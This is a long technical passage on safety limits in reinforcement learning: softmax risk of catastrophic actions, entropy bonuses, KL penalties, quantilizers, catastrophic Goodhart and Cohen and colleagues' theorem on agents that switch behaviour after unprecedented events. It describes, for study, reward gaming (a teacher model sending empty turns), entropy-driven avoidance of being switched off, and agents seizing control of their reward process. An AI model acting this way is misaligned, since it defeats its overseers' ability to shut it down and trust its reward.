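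For a softmax policy with value error ε, d is at most ε/(2τ). The resulting limit is often useless. With ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.36, for example, it exceeds 1 after eight steps. The log-ratio bound works much better over long horizons. Under it, the probability of deletion rises by at most a factor of exp(2ε/τ), here about 1.74, and the bound T·p rises by the same factor however large T is. If the bound is one in a million with a perfect estimate, an error of 0.1 raises it to about 1.7 in a million.

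A policy change that obeys a log-ratio bound also can't make a zero probability positive or a positive probability zero. Over unlimited time, the file agent therefore remains either certain never to delete or certain to delete eventually, whichever it was before the change. Additive continuity doesn't guarantee this, because even a small additive change can move a probability to or from zero.

A policy with full support can still have a good chance of lasting forever if its temperature keeps falling. Suppose the probability of deletion at step t is at most δ/(t(t+1)). These limits add up to exactly δ over all future steps, so the total risk is at most δ. The temperature at step t then has to satisfy

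τ_t ≤ Δ / ln(k·t(t+1)/δ)

For the file agent with δ at one in a million, this comes to about 0.24 at step one million. The sensitivity limit keeps rising with ln(t), so no single Lipschitz constant holds for every step. The minimum cooling rate from the bandit problem, 1/τ = ln(t)/Δ, is too slow to prevent a catastrophe. It leaves a probability of roughly 1/t of a bad action at step t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. An agent on this schedule is certain to delete the files at some point, even though its average loss goes to zero.

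### The same jump in the environment

An agent that never deletes anything may still lose the files if an edit can corrupt the disk. If each edit has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so, the risk over a million edits is 0.1 percent, a thousand times the one-in-a-million target. Lowering the temperature further would hardly help. Over unlimited time, a policy that gives deletion zero probability keeps the files safe only if the environment's probability of losing them is also exactly zero.

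Researchers in model checking, which verifies properties of a system from a mathematical model of it, have studied the effect of small errors in such probabilities. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) give an example in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*. At each step a process moves to a goal with probability p, moves to a dead end with probability q, or stays where it is. It eventually reaches the goal with probability p/(p+q). The example sets q = p², so this probability equals 1/(1+p), which approaches 1 as p approaches zero. But at p = 0 the process never moves, so the probability is 0. If the goal stands for a catastrophe, an analyst who rounds a tiny p down to zero will conclude that the catastrophe is impossible when it is almost certain.

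Whether an event is certain depends only on which transitions are possible. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to decide whether an agent can guarantee with probability 1 that it reaches a target when it knows the transition probabilities only within certain limits. The algorithm checks only whether the agent can give its next move a nonzero probability, however small, of leading to a given set of states, whatever the true transition probabilities are, and whether the environment can do the same whatever the agent chooses.

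To avoid the jump, Meggendorfer and colleagues assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible and is unsure only of their probabilities. Under this Constant-Support Assumption, they prove that total reward and long-run average reward change continuously with the probabilities. Limiting the total variation distance from an estimated model P̂ does not guarantee that the assumption holds if P̂ gives some transition zero probability, because any positive limit lets that transition become possible. They write that limiting the KL divergence always guarantees it. More exactly, a limit on KL(P‖P̂) prevents P from allowing a transition that P̂ rules out, but a loose limit still lets P rule out a transition that P̂ allows.

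Even with this kind of continuity, a small error in a transition probability can have a large effect. In the example with a goal and a dead end, suppose p and q are independent and both equal 0.001, so that the process reaches the goal half the time. Raising p to 0.002 raises the chance of reaching the goal to two thirds. Doubling p has the same effect if both start at one in a million, although the error is then a thousand times smaller. The explicit constant in the proof by Meggendorfer and colleagues seems too small for such cases. It implies that when the smallest transition probability is tiny, a process visits each state only about once on average, but a process that leaves a state with probability 0.001 per step stays there for a thousand steps on average. The continuity result still holds with a larger constant.

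They need the assumption because they don't discount future reward. Discounted values are continuous even when a new transition appears, so they can barely change when a catastrophe becomes possible. If the file agent never deletes, its discounted value is 10 and its long-run average reward is 1. If it deletes with probability 0.000033 per step and otherwise edits, its discounted value falls only to 9.997, but its long-run average reward falls to 0.

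Small errors also matter when an analyst simplifies a model. Verification tools save time by merging bisimilar states, meaning states that have the same label and lead to equivalent states with the same probabilities. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can hide a large difference in behaviour. In its example, one coin lands on heads forever, while another lands on tails with probability x at each toss and is no longer tossed once it does. The two are bisimilar at x = 0. For any x above zero, the second coin is certain to land on tails eventually, and the standard measure of the difference in behaviour jumps from 0 to its maximum of 1.

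In another of their examples, which compares endless tosses of a fair coin with those of a slightly biased one, the measure jumps although the support stays the same. If each tail scores a point and each head loses one, the fair coin's score swings up and down forever, while the score of a coin biased toward tails grows without limit. This doesn't contradict the continuity result of Meggendorfer and colleagues, because the measure takes the largest difference over a wide class of long-run properties. Ever reaching a catastrophic state in a finite model is a single property, and its probability doesn't jump when the support is constant.

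Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, work out exactly when this distance is continuous. Two copies of the system start from different states, and their random moves can be coordinated. The distance between the states is the lowest probability, over all ways of coordinating the moves, that the copies ever show different labels. It is continuous if some way of coordinating them achieves this minimum and, with probability 1, makes the copies either show different labels or meet in the same state. If they might instead continue forever through different states that only look alike, arbitrarily small errors in the transition probabilities can eventually make their labels differ. In one example, two pairs of states each have a distance of 0.05. After a slight change in the transition probabilities, one distance rises in proportion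 to the change and the other jumps to 1. Fatmi and colleagues also give a polynomial-time test for such jumps, which in their experiments added little to the computation needed for the distance.

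## Policies that plan for their own randomness

The file agent's 28 percent risk of deletion over 10,000 steps falls to about 0.3 percent if the delete command is available at only 100 of them. In general, the lifetime risk is at most N · p, where N is the expected number of steps at which a catastrophic action is available and p is an upper limit on the probability of taking one there. A lower temperature reduces p. The agent can also reduce N by avoiding states where a catastrophic action is available, but it has a reason to do so only if its action values account for its own randomness.

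### Cliff walking

The standard illustration comes from *Q-learning*, a section in the second edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook. An agent has to cross a grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and a cliff runs along the bottom row between them. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The agent follows the ε-greedy rule, picking one of the four directions at random 10 percent of the time.

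The example compares two learning rules. Both keep an estimate Q(s,a) for every state and action, and after each step they move it part of the way toward a target:

Q-learning target: r + γ · max_b Q(s′,b)

Sarsa target: r + γ · Q(s′,a′)

Here a′ is the action the agent actually chooses in the next state, random or not. Sarsa's values therefore depend on the exploration policy the agent is following, as *On-Policy Learning*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, points out. Q-learning instead values the next state as if the agent will act greedily from then on.

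The Q-learning agent learns the shortest path, along the edge, and its random steps sometimes take it over. The Sarsa agent learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward while learning, because it falls less often. Each step along the edge has a 2.5 percent chance of going over, so an agent that takes ten such steps falls about 22 percent of the time, for an average penalty of about 22. One row higher, the agent falls only if it takes two random downward steps in succession, which has a probability of about 0.0006, and the detour adds only two steps. If exploration is gradually reduced to zero, both agents learn the path along the edge.

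A fall in this example brings a large penalty but is not catastrophic, since the agent starts again. How cautious a policy Sarsa learns also depends on the expected loss, which can be tiny when the residual probability is small. Suppose the file agent can choose a second workspace that has no delete command but gives slightly less reward per edit. At τ = 1, an agent that accounts for the risk of deletion would give up at most 0.00033 of reward per step to use the second workspace, even though staying in the first makes deletion nearly certain within a million steps.

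### What the soft Bellman equation adds

An agent that receives an entropy bonus at every step has another reason to avoid the edge. Under the soft Bellman equation, the value of the next state s′ is τ ln Σ_b exp(Q(s′,b)/τ). Suppose m actions in that state have the same value q, and the rest are so much worse that their exponentials are negligible. The state's value is then about q + τ ln m. The second term is 1.39τ where all four directions are good and 1.10τ at the edge of the cliff, where only three are, so the agent loses 0.29τ of bonus on each step there even if it never falls.

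A KL penalty has a similar effect. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, tested G-learning, which penalizes divergence from a reference policy most strongly early in learning. In a version of cliff walking where the penalty for a fall is only 5, their agent avoided the cliff even better than one using a variant of Sarsa. They explain that ruling out downward moves near the cliff has a high information cost. If the reference policy picks evenly among four directions, a policy that rules out one of them has a KL divergence of at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29.

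An entropy bonus and a KL penalty have different effects when some states offer more actions than others. Adding an action to a state always adds a positive term to the sum in the soft Bellman equation, however bad the action is. With an entropy bonus, the file agent therefore rates a workspace with a delete command slightly above an otherwise identical one without it. An agent with this bonus avoids the cliff only because moving down would be useful elsewhere. With a KL penalty toward a uniform choice among the available commands, the file agent prefers the workspace without the delete command by about 0.41β per step, because there it doesn't have to suppress a command that the reference policy would use a third of the time.

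An action that ends the episode costs the agent all later bonuses. The entropy of a choice among n actions is at most ln n, so the discounted total of those bonuses is at most

τ · (ln n + γ ln n + γ² ln n + …) = τ · ln(n) / (1−γ)

At τ = 1, with four actions and γ = 0.99, this comes to about 139. A reward of 1 at every step is worth 100 at the same discount factor, so the agent can lose more in bonuses than in rewards.

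This loss grows in proportion to the temperature, so raising the temperature doesn't weaken the deterrent. Suppose there are no rewards at all and one of the four actions always ends the episode. The soft-optimal policy then picks that action with probability about exp(−ln(3)/(1−γ)), or about 2 × 10^−48 at γ = 0.99, at any temperature. The same effect made the file agent far less likely to delete everything when the bonus stopped at deletion. But the agent loses this protection if the designer models the catastrophe as a state in which the episode and the bonus continue.

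### Agents that avoid finishing

The bonus also discourages endings that the designer wants. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, studied this with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used learning algorithm with an entropy bonus. In their simplest task, an agent moves along a chain of five positions and loses 0.05 reward per step until it reaches the end. At a temperature of 0.2, acting at random earns a bonus of about 0.14 per step, so the agent gains a net 0.09 per step by never reaching the end. With the temperature fixed at this level, it hardly learned to finish. A simulated two-legged robot that was supposed to walk forward instead did the splits and stayed on the ground, which lengthened its episodes and increased its total bonus. If a user can end the episode by switching the agent off, the bonus also discourages the agent from allowing that.

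For continuous actions, such as the force of a motor, the effect can reverse because entropy is negative when the policy concentrates its probability in a narrow range. For example, a policy that chooses uniformly within an interval of width 0.1 has an entropy of ln 0.1, or about −2.3. When entropy is negative, the bonus becomes a penalty on every step, and the agent can avoid it by ending the episode early, even by failing.

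Yu and colleagues tried leaving the bonus out of the value estimates and using it only when updating the policy in the current state. The values still average over the policy's own random actions, as Sarsa's do, so the agent has a reason to avoid places where a random step would reduce its reward. It performed at least as well as standard SAC on most of their tasks. In two tasks where a robot had to push an object and could break a safety rule at most once per 2,000 steps, standard SAC still exceeded the limit after five million steps of training, while the changed version met it. Yu and colleagues suspect the bonus caused trouble there mainly because its size kept changing during training, which made the values harder to learn.

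### Keeping viable actions available

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, argue for the entropy bonus as a safety measure. They call an action viable if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it. If a policy takes only viable actions, its entropy in a given state is at most the logarithm of the number of viable actions there. An agent that maximizes reward plus entropy therefore tends to avoid states with few viable actions and states that lead to them.

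The first example is a small grid world where a fence around the cliff makes moves over the edge unavailable. As the temperature rises, the most likely path to the goal runs farther from the cliff. If the agent maximizes entropy alone and starts on the left, it heads for the top left corner instead of the goal.

Massiani and colleagues measure robustness by the expected discounted sum of a policy's future entropy. They prove that the optimal policy's score on this measure never falls as the temperature rises. They rely on experiments, not a proof, for the claim that a higher score makes failure under noise less likely.

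The experiments used SAC policies trained at different temperatures with a penalty for failure. Each policy then took its most likely action in each state (its mode), with random noise added to that action. One task rewarded the agent for leaning a pendulum toward an angle it could not hold, with failure at 90 degrees from upright. In the other, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling. The table gives the share of episodes without a failure, averaged over 25 training runs.

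| Temperature | Pendulum, noise up to 1 | Pendulum, noise up to 2 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 0% | 92% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 66% | 96% | 95% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% |

Agents trained at higher temperatures withstood much more noise, up to a point. They also earned less reward, and some of the hopping robots learned to stand still. The hopper results varied a lot between training runs. Both tasks ended the episode at failure, so the lost bonus acted as an extra penalty that grew with the temperature.

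Always taking the policy's most probable action removes the residual probability on actions with low soft values, but it also removes the smoothness of softmax. The resulting policy is greedy on the soft values, so, as with any greedy policy, a small change in those values near a tie can abruptly switch the chosen action.

The full softmax policy still gives every unviable action some probability. Massiani and colleagues replaced the constraint against falling with a penalty and proved that a large enough penalty keeps the probability of each unviable action below any chosen limit δ > 0. The penalty in their proof grows with the temperature and with ln(1/δ). In their grid, the agent stays trapped after a fall but still collects the full entropy bonus, and a high enough temperature outweighs any fixed penalty.

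The penalty also has to be larger if failure comes long after the mistake that made it unavoidable, because the agent discounts future penalties. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty delayed by 50 steps counts for about a thirteenth as much.

### Tasks that need precise actions

The entropy bonus steers the agent away from the only safe or successful course when that course leaves little room for error, as it sometimes does. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which each action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, where a second action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 and any other loses 20. A positive first action leads to a bad state, where every second action loses 1.

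An agent that can act precisely should choose the good state and earn 1. But at τ = 1, confining the second action to an interval a tenth as wide reduces entropy by ln 10, or 2.3, which outweighs the reward advantage of 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the soft value of a first action is −0.603 if it leads to the good state and −0.304 if it leads to the bad one, so the exact softmax policy picks the bad state 57 percent of the time. SAC did worse when Zhang and colleagues trained it on this problem, because its bell-shaped policy settled on the wrong half of the range. Almost all of its attempts ended in the loss of 1. They also ran proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm, without an entropy bonus, and it learned the right choice.

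They also prove, more generally, that one can add states to any Markov decision process with continuous actions that leave the ordinary optimal policy unchanged but make the entropy-regularized one as bad as the worst policy available. The proof tailors these states to a given temperature, so it doesn't show how often such states occur in practice.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that such cases do occur. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a curved track, flying a quadrotor by setting the speeds of its four rotors, and controlling a four-legged robot. SAC learned well with a simplified model of the quadrotor. At one point in the vehicle task, the vehicle was about to leave the track, and only a small range of steering and braking actions would have brought it back. SAC steered it farther away. Off the track, many actions were about equally bad, so the agent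 could spread its probability widely and collect a larger entropy bonus.

To test whether the bonus was responsible, they trained a second set of values without it and used those wherever the two sets disagreed strongly. The average score rose from −2,004 to −1,250 for the vehicle and from −475 to −248 for the quadrotor. The vehicle scores varied by several hundred points between runs, so the quadrotor result is clearer. The bonus helped in other tasks. In one, the agent had to go around a wall to reach its goal, and SAC learned to do this while PPO got stuck in front of the wall.

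The vehicle and the cliff walker respond to the same incentive. Near the cliff, the states with more good actions are also the safer ones, so the bonus reduces N. The vehicle, however, must act precisely to stay safe, and it loses no bonus by leaving the track because it can still act freely afterwards.

### Harm that leaves the agent free to act

An entropy bonus depends only on the agent's own choices, so it does nothing to prevent harm to others that leaves those choices open. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) propose such an objective as a complete theory of behaviour in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*. They suggest that the goal of behaviour is to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as possible, with rewards only as a means of doing so. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* writes this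 objective as a discounted sum of the entropy of the agent's actions and the entropy of the states that follow. Such an agent has a reason to stay alive, but no reason to avoid harming someone else unless the harm also limits its own future.

Suppose the file agent gets a fourth command that sends the user's private documents to a stranger. The command earns no reward and leaves every file and every other command in place, so it has the same value as asking the user a question. At τ = 1, the agent sends the documents with probability 0.21 per step, with or without the bonus.

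## KL penalties: what a reference policy rules out and what it lets through

A KL penalty can stop the file agent from sending private documents to a stranger, while an entropy bonus doesn't. Suppose the designer builds the reference policy from records of human assistants, and this policy edits with probability 0.6, asks the user a question with probability about 0.4, and sends private documents to a stranger once in a million steps. At β = 1, the KL-regularized agent sends the documents about once in two million steps, and it would never send them if the reference policy never did.

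### What the penalty weight guarantees

Both facts follow from the earlier formula, in which the KL-regularized policy is π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Z(s). It keeps every zero of the reference policy, and it also limits how much the agent can raise a positive probability. Let R be the difference between the highest and the lowest action value in the state. The numerator contains at most exp(Q_max/β). The denominator Z(s) is the average of exp(Q/β) under the reference policy, so it is at least exp(Q_min/β). Therefore

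π*(a|s) ≤ π_ref(a|s) · exp(R/β)

If a single reward rates a whole response, R is the range of possible rewards. In a problem with many steps, if rewards span a range r, action values span at most r/(1−γ). This bound also holds when the penalty applies at every step, because the soft value of a state lies between its lowest and highest action values.

The limit holds even if the rewards are wrong, as long as they stay within their range. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the factor exp(R/β) is about 22,000, so a response with a reference probability of one in a billion has a probability of at most about 22 in a million. Halving β to 0.05 squares the factor, which raises the limit to 0.485. If that response has a reward of 1 and every other response has a reward of 0, the policy chooses it about a third of the time.

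### What a KL budget allows

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that training procedures often adjust β to hold the KL divergence near a target. The designer then knows only the budget B, the most that the policy may diverge from the reference. With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Take any event with reference probability p, and let x be its probability under the trained policy. The KL divergence between the two policies is at least the divergence between "event" and "no event" alone:

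KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ x ln(x/p) + (1−x) ln((1−x)/(1−p))

A policy reaches equality if it changes only how often the event happens and otherwise follows the reference. The terms x ln x and (1−x) ln(1−x) add up to at least −ln 2, and dropping the positive term −(1−x) ln(1−p) only loosens the inequality. Rearranging gives

x ≤ (B + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

For B = 10 and p = one in a billion, the limit is 10.69/20.72, or 0.52, and a policy can reach it almost exactly. So 10 nats are enough to raise an event's probability from one in a billion to about one half. The same 10 nats can raise a reference probability of one in 10^100 to about 4 percent.

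A limit on KL divergence only weakly restricts rare events because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference's, weighted by the policy's probability. Suppose the reference gives an event a one-in-a-billion chance. To keep its probability under the trained policy below one in a million with the KL limit alone, the designer would have to set the limit at about 0.000006 nats for the whole task, which leaves almost no room to improve on the reference. The limit only determines which policies are possible, though. Training will make a catastrophic event more likely only if the rewards favor it.

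### Quantilizers

Designers can also limit the probability ratio directly. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent of this type called a quantilizer. In the description in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), it picks at random from the top few percent of a reference distribution, after sorting the actions by expected utility. Carey (2019) gives the formal definition in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Starting from the best action, one goes down the ranking until the reference probabilities add up to q, counting the last action only in part if necessary. The agent then chooses among these actions in proportion to their reference probabilities. Dividing by q makes the probabilities add up to 1, so

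π_q(a) ≤ π_ref(a) / q

Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm that action a does, whether or not the designer knows about it. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference policy's, or ten times when q = 0.1.

The file agent's earlier reference policy gives editing a probability of 0.6, asking 0.399 and deletion 0.001. If a programming error again leads the agent to rate deletion at 11, it deletes with probability 0.002 as a quantilizer with q = 0.5 and 0.97 as a KL-regularized agent with β = 0.1.

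Taylor also proved that this guarantee is the best available. In Carey's restatement, if the hidden part of the true reward has an upper limit, no strategy with the same largest ratio to the reference has a better worst case. A strategy that takes an action the reference never takes has no worst-case limit, because the reference's average harm does not constrain the harm from that action.

The upper limit matters because the designer may know only that the reference policy does well on average. Suppose half of the human assistants' actions do 100 units of hidden harm and the other half do 100 units of hidden good. Their average is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only from the harmful half. Carey proves that when hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the reference has a guarantee.

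Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, using recorded human play as the reference. They outperformed agents trained purely on the flawed reward in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better at controlling a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at car driving and video pinball. The guarantee applied only to the pinball task, and even there it didn't strictly cover the agents, because they learned an approximation of the quantilizer from samples of human play.

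The ratio limit also weakens when the agent makes a new choice at each step. With q = 0.1, ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions 10^10 times as likely as under the reference. MIRI mentions poor behaviour in repeated games as a known weakness. Choosing once among complete plans keeps the limit at 1/q, but the agent then needs about 1/q samples from the reference to find a plan in the top fraction. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online post, argues that this computation gains little, because a quantilizer is more powerful than its reference only to the extent that it is also more dangerous.

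A pure quantilizer's action probabilities aren't continuous in the action values. In the file example with q = 0.3 and no programming error, the agent always edits. If the estimate for asking rises slightly above the one for editing, it always asks, just as a greedy agent would. Carey's definition allows any order among tied actions, so at an exact tie the agent may do either. If every action has a tiny reference probability, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes little, but one small error can reorder thousands of near-tied actions. However the ranking changes, the probability of deletion never exceeds its reference probability divided by q, which is 0.001/0.3, or about 0.0033.

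KL-regularized policies and quantilizers are the two ends of one family of policies. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers an agent that maximizes its expected score minus a multiple of a Rényi divergence from the reference. At order 1, this is the KL divergence, and the solution is the exponential formula. At infinite order, it is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, and the solution is a quantilizer. The post also points out that a strict ratio limit can keep useful behavior rare. If an AI system can solve Sudoku puzzles but not in the way people do, its imitation of a person will rarely solve one, and neither will a quantilizer built on that imitation.

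### Catastrophic Goodhart

The bound exp(R/β) is useless if the reward has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues study this case for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns from people's judgements to score a language model's responses. The score, or proxy reward, is the sum of the true utility and an error. Their results depend on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential exp(−at) with a > 0, and light-tailed otherwise.

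If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target average proxy reward and any limit on KL divergence, however small, there is provably a policy that meets both. One such policy raises the probability of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and otherwise follows the reference. Each of these rare responses has a reward above t, so together they add at least about c to the average. If the reference exceeds t with probability 1/t³ and c = 10, then at t = 1,000 the policy produces such a response 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.15 nats. At t = one million, it does so once in 100,000 responses, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the reference exceeded t with probability exp(−t) instead, the divergence would stay near 10 nats for every large t.

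Such a policy matches the reference almost all the time, so it gains essentially no true utility if that utility is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, not necessarily that it does irreparable harm. But if the extreme responses do irreparable harm, a rate of one in 100,000 means that harm happens often in a widely used system. A fixed penalty weight doesn't help, because Z is infinite for every β when the reward has a heavy upper tail. The objective then has no maximum, and the exponential formula no longer defines a policy.

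Independent, light-tailed errors are much less of a problem. For a proxy reward V + X, with utility V and error X, the exponential weight splits into exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If both factors have finite averages, the policy favours high utility exactly as it would without the error. But independence is a strong assumption, and it isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of utility. In one example, the reward model makes large errors on responses of middling utility and none on the rest, so nearly all of the highest-scoring responses have middling utility.

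Quantilizers have the same problem. Kwa and colleagues also consider choosing at random among responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the proxy's errors are independent of utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail, average utility falls back to the reference policy's as the threshold rises. The ratio limit still caps the harm, but the agent loses the benefit of optimizing.

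To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, the researchers scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open models. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 sequences generated by a chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed in most cases, although the larger model's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for high-scoring sequences by optimization. Using the best one in one percent of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.026, so they found no way to exploit this reward model with a small KL divergence. However, they could search only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and they expect that future reward models may have heavier tails.

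Because errors and utility are probably not independent in practice, they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked. A bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart and restores the limit exp(R/β), but it can also introduce errors. For example, if a designer clips the profits and losses of a stock-trading agent, the agent will treat all losses beyond the cutoff as equally bad.

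Other researchers have tried to correct the reward model instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares an ordinary reward model with one trained to give cautious scores. Removing the KL penalty made the policy much worse with the ordinary model but better with the cautious one, even though the policy trained on cautious scores ended up far from the reference in KL divergence. A large divergence is therefore not always a sign of bad behaviour, and a small one doesn't rule it out.

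### When the reference only imitates a trusted policy

All the guarantees above are relative to the reference policy, so they offer little protection if the reference is unsafe. Designers usually can't use the policy they trust, such as the behaviour of careful human assistants, as the reference. Instead, they train a model to predict the actions recorded from that policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine what goes wrong with such a reference in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

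KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the divergence from one policy to another can be large even when both are close to a third. Suppose a careful assistant never deletes everything, and an imitation of it does so with probability 0.001 but otherwise behaves the same way. The divergence from the assistant to the imitation is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats. If an agent behaves exactly like the imitation, the divergence from the agent to the imitation is zero. But the divergence from the agent to the assistant is infinite, because the agent sometimes does what the assistant never does.

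Training an imitator reduces only the divergence from the trusted policy to the imitation. This penalizes the imitator heavily for giving a low probability to something the person did, but hardly at all for leaving a little probability on something the person would never do. An imitator that reasons correctly can't avoid leaving some. Suppose it starts by treating every possible rate of deletion as equally likely. After n steps without a deletion, Bayes' rule puts the probability of a deletion at the next step at 1/(n+2), or about one in a million after a million safe steps. An agent allowed a KL divergence of 10 nats from this imitator could raise that probability to 0.76.

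A language model's softmax over tokens gives every finite response some probability, including catastrophic ones. A KL-regularized policy gives zero probability to any response that its reference policy does, but a learned softmax reference doesn't give any finite response zero probability.

### The theorem on unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an idealized imitator, more data does not make the leftover probabilities too small to matter. The imitator predicts the person's actions by Solomonoff induction, which averages over all computer programs that could be generating them. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every additional bit of length, and Bayes' rule then adjusts the weights to fit the data.

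Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the agent being about to email the White House for the first time. Once E happens, there is a policy that earns more than any chosen value v below the maximum and whose KL divergence from the imitator, over its whole remaining life, is less than Δ bits, where

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. K(U) is the length needed to compute the agent's utility function, and K(E) is the length needed to recognize the event. The third term is the length needed to compute the target value multiplied by the probability ξ that the imitator gave to the history so far. A search program uses this product to check whether it has found a good enough policy. The constant d covers the length of the search program.

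The proof pairs every program in the average with a modified copy that behaves like the original until E happens and then switches to maximizing the utility function. Writing the switch takes at most Δ extra bits, so the copy starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Both make the same predictions until E happens, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. The modified copies together therefore hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight when E happens. The imitator then gives every future sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the maximizing policy gives it, so the KL divergence is at most Δ bits, however long the agent acts.

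The amount of training data doesn't appear in the formula. More data helps only because simple events occur along the way, so the events that have not yet happened take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, and reaching step number 10^100, for example, is itself a simple new event. An agent that is willing to wait can imitate the reference without using any of its KL budget until a suitable event occurs, then use all of it.

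The theorem matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues take this premise from earlier work, on the grounds that an agent may be able to secure maximal reward forever only by taking control of the process that rewards it. The size of Δ also matters. If the programs total 1,000 characters at 8 bits each, Δ is 8,000 bits, or about 5,500 nats, far more than the 10 or 20 nats that Cohen and colleagues allow per conversation in their experiment. But the limit applies to the agent's whole life, and allowing 10 nats for each of 1,000 conversations would exceed it.

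### Limiting total variation instead

A limit on total variation distance would be worse than a KL limit, even with a perfectly trusted reference. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent maximizes its value under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely than under the reference are those with the highest value. Moving a given amount of probability to an action adds the same total variation distance however unlikely the action was under the reference, so the agent moves as much as the limit allows to the action it rates highest.

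Suppose a trusted assistant edits with probability 0.6, asks with probability 0.4 and never deletes, but the agent wrongly rates deletion above both. If the agent's policy must stay within total variation distance 0.1 of the assistant's, the agent moves 0.1 of probability from asking to deleting. Any finite KL limit would keep the probability of deletion at zero.

### A teacher that stops talking

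Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy played a teacher and another played a student. The researchers trained the teacher to make the student's replies sound positive, and a small sentiment model scored those replies from 0 to 1. Mixtral without this training was the reference policy. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

The researchers couldn't find a workable weight for the usual fixed KL penalty per token. Either the teacher found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became too small to matter, or the teacher never started to learn. So they designed the teacher's policy to keep its KL divergence within a fixed budget for the whole conversation. They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat teachers because it earned much less reward than the others.

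The teachers learned to send empty turns. These tended to draw empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Because empty turns take few tokens, many of them fit into one conversation, and the 20-nat teachers switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. Starting the run of empty turns used much of the KL budget, but continuing it used very little, since a model that predicts text readily continues a simple pattern. The 10-nat teachers' budget was too small to produce empty turns reliably, but they still used nearly all of it moving toward that behavior.

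GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of conversations. The table gives the share of comparisons in which it chose the teacher with the larger budget. The untrained model counts as having a budget of zero.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against untrained | 11.3% (±3.6) | 4.0% (±2.2) |
| 10 nats against untrained | 15.3% (±4.1) | 29.0% (±5.1) |
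| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% (±4.3) | 14.3% (±4.0) |

A KL budget of 10 nats lets a policy make any event certain if the event's probability under the reference policy is at least exp(−10), or about one in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher is farther in KL divergence from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. KL divergence allows this because it does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

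They also doubled the length of the conversation without changing the budget. Although this halved the allowance per token, the share of empty turns stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20 nats, because more of the conversation came after the switch. They therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence rather than the divergence per token.

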